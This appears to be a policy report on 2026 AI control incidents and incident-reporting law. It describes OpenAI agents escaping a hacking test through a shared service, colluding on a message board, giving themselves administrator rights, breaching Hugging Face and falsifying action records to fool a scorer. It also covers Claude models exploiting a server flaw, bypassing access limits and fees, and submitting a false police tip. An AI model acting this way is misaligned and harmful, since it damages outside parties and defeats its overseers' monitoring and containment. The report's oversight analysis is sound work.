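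OpenAI came closer to stopping the agents on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. When the service crashed a week later, responders found that agents had given themselves administrator rights. They closed that route, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog. Staff had noticed the messages at least twice by then, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant.

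On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that exposed its agents' breach of Hugging Face, six days after the agents had left Hugging Face's systems. Two days before the alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Nine days passed between the break-in and the notice to Hugging Face, but only about one of them came after the alert, so detecting the breach sooner would have helped Hugging Face far more than speeding up notification after the alert.

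Hugging Face had reported the then-unknown intruder to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent but called for openness, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's report does not mention notifying any government agency, but whether the law required notification is a separate question.

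The public account changed as OpenAI learned more. After the company spoke at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and shut the operation down. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that rebuilding the service had cleared the message board as a side effect. The first account suggests that OpenAI knew about the problem and tried unsuccessfully to fix it. According to the second, the people who rebuilt the service had not recognised the problem, which calls for better communication inside the company as well as better software.

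### Two investigations

The Cyber Safety Review Board no longer existed, so OpenAI chose the outside investigators itself. It invited METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers a much narrower set of questions than OpenAI's, in more detail. It is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

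| | OpenAI | METR with Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI's staff, with the security firm CrowdStrike checking key findings | Three researchers, over six days at OpenAI |
| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, almost all of it from 7 July |
| Questions | How the breach happened, why safeguards failed and what to change | Which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they collaborated or hid anything, and how the test contributed |
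| Access | Company systems, security logs and training records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Evidence quoted | Mainly a log of events, timed to the minute | Many of the agents' messages and up to 30 word-for-word excerpts of their reasoning |

The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's technical report explains the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. The agents had worked out how to generate the codes within hours of setting up their main message board, but in their reasoning they assumed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's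 version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, is closer to METR's explanation than OpenAI's technical report is. The difference matters to anyone designing a test, because the agents already had the answers, so hiding them would not have removed the motive METR found.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions so that the imagined scorer would accept their work. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found false results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small experiments such as making a command appear to return a different word. Both findings could be true if OpenAI keeps another log that the agents could not reach, but METR thought a scorer would probably have used transcripts like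 those it examined. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not resolve the conflict. An outside investigator should therefore ask early where a company keeps its logs and whether the agents could have changed them.

OpenAI quoted several agents that declined to join the attack, without saying how many there were. METR's counts show that such refusals were a weak safeguard. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly.

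### Terms for the outside investigators

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also chose the dates. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It withheld some figures and limited the excerpts of reasoning to protect its intellectual property. In return, METR could publish the main terms and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

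A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued that this control meant nobody could call the report independent "in any sense". METR acknowledged worrying that a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and said this influenced its judgments about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

The reader's objection goes too far, because METR published findings that conflict with OpenAI's, and OpenAI supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps. A planned two-day visit with about 285 transcripts grew into six days with about 1,300. OpenAI's control over what METR could examine is a bigger problem than its control over the wording. The terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so METR had no mandate to examine why staff let the test continue on 27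 June, which a regulator would probably ask first.

METR also had no access to the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. It saw only one transcript from before 7 July and did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR could not explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest, and OpenAI's report does not explain it either. METR suspected that some outside process had ended their runs. If that process was unrelated to the attack, Hugging Face was lucky that the damage was not worse.

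Some transcripts were also too long for three people to read in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, analyse most of the material. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR saw no deliberate lying but could not rule it out. Future investigators could have another company's model check a sample, if the developer can arrange for that model to handle the transcripts confidentially.

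### What others can use

The agents had no direct internet connection, but the service that supplied their software did. OpenAI's repair on 5 July closed one way through that service, and agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers, so that a single flaw is not enough to let an agent out. A regulator or testing institute can ask any developer which shared services its test environment can reach, and what would stop an agent that took one over.

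Monitoring has to cover tests as well as products. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not monitor these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, so they may do less well on the next unfamiliar problem.

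An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. In June and July, different people at OpenAI knew about the messages, the internet access and the stolen administrator rights, but the company did not combine what they knew. A central response process needs a shared record of earlier anomalies and a named person who can stop a test. Other developers can test their own process with little effort by planting a minor warning with one team and checking a month later whether it has reached the person responsible.

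OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22%), and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Companies that use the test can remove the impossible tasks or give credit to agents that correctly report that they cannot finish. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely in such cases.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A common log would also show whether a strange event in one test had happened before.

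### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI withdrew the ExploitGym test on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI acted partly because of the breach and partly because it had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

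The company also began monitoring all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Monitoring increases the computing power needed for this work by roughly 20%. This figure is useful to a regulator considering a similar requirement because it shows that the extra computing power is substantial but manageable for a large developer.

Staff who receive a top-priority alert must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems. The agents had reached these by 14:43, so the new rule could have prevented the theft if staff had worked out in time which test to pause.

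On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new procedure that lets any employee propose an incident for disclosure and appeal to senior leaders if overruled. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other companies can take longer, as a breach like Hugging Face's probably would.

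Despite the August measures, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This decision was much more cautious than the one in June, when staff had let the agents continue. On 28 September, during the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues.

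By 23 October, OpenAI had strengthened its containment and used its strongest models to search for ways out, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI published its broader account of the changes on 18 November. Training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.

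OpenAI has therefore acted on all three main lessons: separate barriers, monitoring of tests and a clearer response process. The public evidence that these changes work still comes mostly from OpenAI. A follow-up visit by METR, with permission to examine them, would be a sensible next step.

### An ordinary failure or a new risk?

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. The experts have a strong case, because OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials, connected their software service to the internet and carried on after an alert. Dubach argues on a personal blog that explanations blaming only the model are weak, because security, tools and identity checks all surround it.

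Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more alarmed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Poor network security does not explain why agents with separate tasks began dividing up work, or why some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. This behaviour was not unique to OpenAI's agents. METR notes reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards.

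Better security would probably have prevented this breach, but it would not have removed the model behaviour that led to it. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, also attributed the breach to "a combination" of inadequate controls and models that had advanced faster than expected. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the breach to argue for stronger standards across the industry. That is reasonable, provided it does not distract from the decisions OpenAI got wrong.

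If the breach was an ordinary security failure, Hugging Face, the makers of the faulty software, the owners of the leaked keys and perhaps a cyber agency needed to know which systems the agents had touched and what to repair. Most of that information became urgent only when an outsider was at risk.

If the behaviour was also new, other developers, government testing institutes and the designers of ExploitGym needed a warning too, preferably in May or June. OpenAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers models' ability to act autonomously, but neither of OpenAI's August accounts mentions a warning to the other members. OpenAI would have needed only a few sentences to explain that agents with impossible tasks were using a shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet. This warning would have let every other member search its own logs for the same behaviour,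 while revealing very little about OpenAI's training methods.

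## Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures and the US federal reporting process

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had overstepped their tasks on websites belonging to others, including US government agencies. These cases were much milder than OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. Even so, a White House task force declared the same day that AI developers must report such incidents.

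### What Claude did

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool that fetches web pages for Claude

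Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved government websites and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but two of the names became public anyway.

The first was the State Department, which received 20 applications for non-immigrant visas from a model under test. The model sent them through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August, according to a department official cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department processed none of them, and the official said its systems were not compromised. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model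 found the real form and submitted it incomplete. If Anthropic had noticed the application in May, it could probably have prevented the other 19.

The second was the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

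The other cases involved more technical skill. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool it needed on a university's server. It found a script on the server that would return any file, and used it to copy the script's own code. The code had an injection flaw, which lets an outsider's input run as a command, and the model used this flaw to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and sent requests directly to the server behind the map. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, the same model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

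Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The police tip is different because nothing was blocking the model, and Anthropic thinks it was just producing example content. Training a model to give up sooner would help prevent incidents like the one involving the university server, but would do little to stop it from inventing witnesses.

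Anthropic considered the October cases significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. In those earlier incidents, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, the organisation that had investigated OpenAI's agents, for an independent eight-week investigation that could be extended. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff could share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's in July.

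Anthropic itself judged that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This would have stopped the police tip but not the database query, which happened during a researcher's ordinary work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) shows that the disclosures cover internal use as well as tests. For internal use, Anthropic is relying on moving to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report, but it already knew what those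 cases looked like, so the tools may be less effective against new ones.

### Eighty-one days

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The delay was longer than the two months given in their statement, and most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submitted the tip | 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | 0 |
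| Anthropic discovered it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic told the police | 7 October (police) or 8 October (Anthropic) | 81 or 82 |
| Anthropic published its report | 9 October | 83 |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also dates the notice to 7 October. The two sides met the next day, so Anthropic may be using the meeting's date for the notice.

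Almost 90% of the wait came from the failure to detect the incident sooner, so a rule requiring notice within an hour of discovery would still have left the police uninformed for ten weeks. The Philadelphia police could not have found out by themselves, because an anonymous tip from a model looks like one from anyone else.

The remaining nine or ten days are harder to excuse. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police did not need the review. Anthropic could have sent them the name of the website, the time and the text of the tip in a short email on 28 September. Once told, the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the tip had reached a detective in July, the police could have spent those extra days looking for a witness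 who did not exist.

Anthropic was still more forthcoming than some competitors. In May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a security test. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a Verge report that Bot Mutiny summarises.

### An order without published rules

President Trump announced the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, days before Anthropic's report. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Axios first published the task force's statement on reporting in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The statement required companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm quickly. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump AI directive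 sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this statement, the task force's first "action", to the visa applications.

The demand has little legal force of its own. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, and a White House task force cannot bind private companies without authority from a statute or a contract they have signed. Congress has passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, but Poireault (2026), in *US*, found key details of the coming rules still uncertain in late September. That law also concerns cyber incidents, and a model that fills in a public form has not necessarily caused one.

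A large developer would still be unwise to ignore the White House. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days, so it can seriously harm a company without a reporting law. Developers will probably report the obvious cases. The doubtful ones are the problem, because without written rules a company must decide for itself whether a form that nobody read is an incident, and how much it can check first and still report "immediately".

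At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to settle such questions and design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The choice is awkward because Michael works at the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the Pentagon also receives the reports, Anthropic will be reporting its failures to an opponent. NIST's testing centre, now called CAISSI, would be a better recipient because, like NASA in aviation, it does not regulate the people who report to it.

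By early December 2026, Michael's process did not appear to have a public form, deadline or contact point, though the administration may have made private arrangements with developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that the task force had begun work. A 120-day period starting then would end in mid-February 2027.

The more detailed federal document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published it on 16 October.

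### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An event can count as a control incident even if it affects no one outside the company.

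A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when Claude exceeded its task and broke into someone else's computer by running commands on the university's server.

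The visa forms fit the definition of a control incident well. The operator wanted a practice form completed, but the model went to a live government site and submitted the real one. Twenty incomplete applications over several months are much harder to dismiss as not "significant" than a single one would be. Hoefer also thinks the case looks like a control incident.

The police tip is harder to classify. It can be read as a minor control incident, because the definition includes implicit limits and no reasonable operator wants a test to send false evidence to homicide detectives. The instructions were partly to blame. Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on whatever page it landed on and had not forbidden it to submit forms, so a lawyer could argue that it did what it was told. Without the word "implicit" in the definition, a company could avoid reporting an incident by pointing to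 its own careless instructions.

The answer would be different in a case of prompt injection, such as if an attacker had hidden text on the homicide page telling any AI agent to name a particular neighbour as the killer, and Claude had followed the instruction and submitted the tip. The tip would be at least as harmful as before, but because an adversary directed Claude's action, the agencies would not treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident. The company would have to look for an attacker and improve the model's resistance to hidden instructions.

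Staff may not know on the first day which of these has happened, because they have to read the page and the transcript to find out. A company should therefore send its first notice before it classifies the event, so that applying the definition doesn't delay the report.

"Near miss" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The federal definition depends on whether the operator's limits failed. The Philadelphia tip was not a near miss, even though a spam filter caught it before it did any damage, because those limits had already failed by the time the tip left Anthropic. It would have been a near miss if the model had written the tip and Anthropic's own software had blocked it from being sent.

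When NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 October, it defined control incidents somewhat differently from the guidance itself, describing them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that escapes its test environment and touches nothing outside it would count under the guidance but perhaps not under NSA's description. This difference would matter to anyone comparing companies' incident totals. The agencies have also left common severity scores for future work and, for now, ask each company to set its own.

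### The ten practices

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) gives guidance that applies most directly to agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision. It describes the guidance as especially relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The practices range from preparing for an incident to reporting it.

| Stage | What companies should do |
|---|---|
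| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

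Some of the advice is ordinary computer security, such as giving an agent access only to what its task requires. Other advice reflects what agents have recently done. Companies should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws, and should restrict communication between agents to intended channels. Companies should also be able to stop an agent quickly.

The agencies recommend limiting an agent to a list of approved sites (an allowlist) where possible. An allowlist containing only the practice site would have kept Anthropic's visa test from reaching the State Department. An allowlist is not possible for a test that uses randomly selected web pages. For that test, Anthropic would have needed saved copies of the pages, or software that let the agent read live pages but not submit anything. The agencies also recommend instructions that clearly state an agent's limits, which might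 have prevented the police tip with almost no effort.

A report draws on the work of detection, response and recovery. According to Hoefer, the agencies call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root-cause analysis. Without the logs, Anthropic could not have told Philadelphia which tip was false, and the police would have had to suspect every anonymous tip from that period.

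The three reporting practices serve people with different needs. An affected party has to find and undo whatever the agent did. The police had to locate one record. The university needed to know which script was faulty and which commands Claude had run, to repair the script and check the server. A company can send such details privately within hours and explain later. European banks already report in stages like this under financial rules.

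Affected parties sometimes notice a problem first, so the agencies also ask companies to create a channel for outside reports. Such a channel would not have helped in Philadelphia, because nobody there could tell that a model had written the tip. Developers could make the channel far more useful by having their test agents identify themselves to every website they visit and provide an address for complaints.

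Government needs to know what the events have in common more than it needs the details of each one. The guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. An agency with reports from several developers could see whether other models also move from a practice site to a live one when the practice site fails, and could then add that situation to its tests. No single victim could discover such a pattern. Notifying the US government is also not enough when the victim is foreign. For example, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into websites run by the Australian government.

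Publication reaches everyone else, including developers with no relationship to these agencies. Anthropic's report served these readers reasonably well. Another company can learn from it to check whether its agents may submit forms, without knowing which university had the faulty script. But leaving out the names made the State Department case hard to assess. The public learned the number of applications from an official, and that number makes the case look like a repeated failure rather than a single slip.

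*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) points out that all ten practices are voluntary. The federal government has therefore issued detailed guidance that isn't binding, and it has yet to publish rules for the reports it does require. Michael could solve much of this problem by adopting the guidance's definitions for the compulsory process.

### Engineers and plaintiffs want the same report

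Hoefer observes that the details an engineer needs to prevent the next incident can also show a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor what the company knew and when.

Anthropic's admission that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions" is a good example. An engineer at another company can read it and add a line about forms to their own instructions that afternoon. But if the tip had reached detectives and they had questioned an innocent person who lived on the street, that person's lawyer would use the same words to argue that Anthropic had thought about purchases and log-ins but carelessly forgotten about forms. A company worried about this could write that "a model made an unexpected submission", which would be true and safe in court but wouldn't help the engineer.

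Several groups have proposed a safe harbour to encourage fuller reports. I would separate the facts in those reports from the analysis, so that the safe harbour doesn't deprive injured people of evidence.

The affected party should get the facts promptly and without conditions, including what the agent did, when, and to which records or systems. The company's candid analysis of its own mistakes could have some protection from use in lawsuits. That protection would make negligence harder to prove, which is a real disadvantage for victims, but plaintiffs could still seek the logs and question the staff. Without any protection, the company might never write the analysis down.

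Near misses are an easier case, because usually nobody has been hurt and there is no claim to weaken. Hoefer cites work by the research organisation GovAI that recommends extending reporting to near misses and encouraging companies to report early and candidly. The protection should still have limits, because if a company reports a near miss, does nothing and hurts somebody in the same way six months later, the earlier report is important evidence that it knew of the danger.

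### What the guidance offers victims

The guidance arguably neglects victims. Its examples of severity factors are the agent's actions and the effect on internal or external systems. The Philadelphia tip damaged no system, but the police were worried about the "real victims, grieving families and investigators" in unsolved cases. A severity score based on damage to computers would have rated the tip near zero.

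The complaint can be overstated. The severity factors are only examples, and affected parties come first in the reporting stage, ahead of government. Much of the rest also protects victims, since an agent confined to its test environment cannot send a false tip. But the guidance gives victims no rights. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the police could not have used the guidance to demand an explanation, or even learned that they had a reason to ask for one.

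The task force demanded that companies remedy harm, but it did not publish what a remedy would involve or who could insist on one. Michael's process could set a deadline for telling affected parties, starting from the day the company detects the incident. When the agencies write the severity scores, they could count harm to people, including false accusations and wasted police time, alongside stolen data.

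## Reporting duties in California and the European Union

In early December 2026 the White House's reporting order still had no published rules, but California and the European Union already required reporting by law. An early case for both arose in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. California officials decided that the breach did not have to be reported, while OpenAI notified the EU.

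### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
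- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to events that actually cause harm, and that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

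The report is short, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal that the public can also use, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. Journalists and competitors cannot obtain the reports through a public-records request, but Cal OES may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

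Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if this kind of rule sets no minimum standards for the assessment, a company that looks less carefully has less to report.

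### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

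The definition of a serious incident, set out by DLA Piper (2025), also depends on harm, but the harm can be indirect. The event must lead "directly or indirectly" to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

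The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which the AI Act itself does not. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The Code also includes serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
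| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery, to the police or another suitable authority |
| New York: RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU: AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU: Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
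| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Under the Code, a developer updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The later reports include a root-cause analysis and any data on related near misses. California lets a developer amend its report but does not require a follow-up.

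The AI Office must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and has no duty to publish individual reports. It can share them with countries outside the EU that sign a confidentiality agreement. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois use essentially California's definition of an incident. From 2027, those two states will therefore receive reports of the same narrow set of events as California, but sooner.

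### The breach under each definition

Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories did not apply. The fourth requires no actual harm, but each of its three conditions is open to argument.

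First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena examined the breach in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation later found that agents had experimented with falsifying records of their actions to satisfy an imagined scorer. That is fairly good evidence of deception, although a lawyer could argue that the agents wanted to fool a scorer rather than OpenAI's monitors. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR published its findings.

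Under the second condition, the law excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law differently, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

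The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think the breach was too far removed from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. One counterargument is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, and these agents had just carried one out. Experts would need access to the evidence to judge whether a much more damaging attack had become materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report is supposed to supply that evidence, so it makes little sense to require that judgment before anyone has to file a report.

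The breach does not fit easily into the AI Act's four kinds of harm either. The agents copied private code and ran their own programs on 41 servers, which may or may not count as serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta doubt that the definition covers the attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

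The clearest difference is therefore that the Code of Practice includes the term "serious cybersecurity breach" and SB 53 has no equivalent. If SB 53 had one, California would not have needed to debate deception or catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's duty in the EU also depended on which models took part in the attack. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in use by customers. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

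### What the duties added

OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July. The Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline, had it applied, on 4 August. OpenAI made a public announcement on 21 July, before both deadlines, with more information than California's short form requires, but a reporting duty matters more when a company would rather not announce anything.

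Two such cases occurred in the same period. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software, and turned a German-language website into a message board. OpenAI had not formally reported either case to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers, who revealed the RubyGems case in September, said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. If so, when a company decides that an incident isn't serious, it doesn't send the regulator the facts the regulator would need to disagree.

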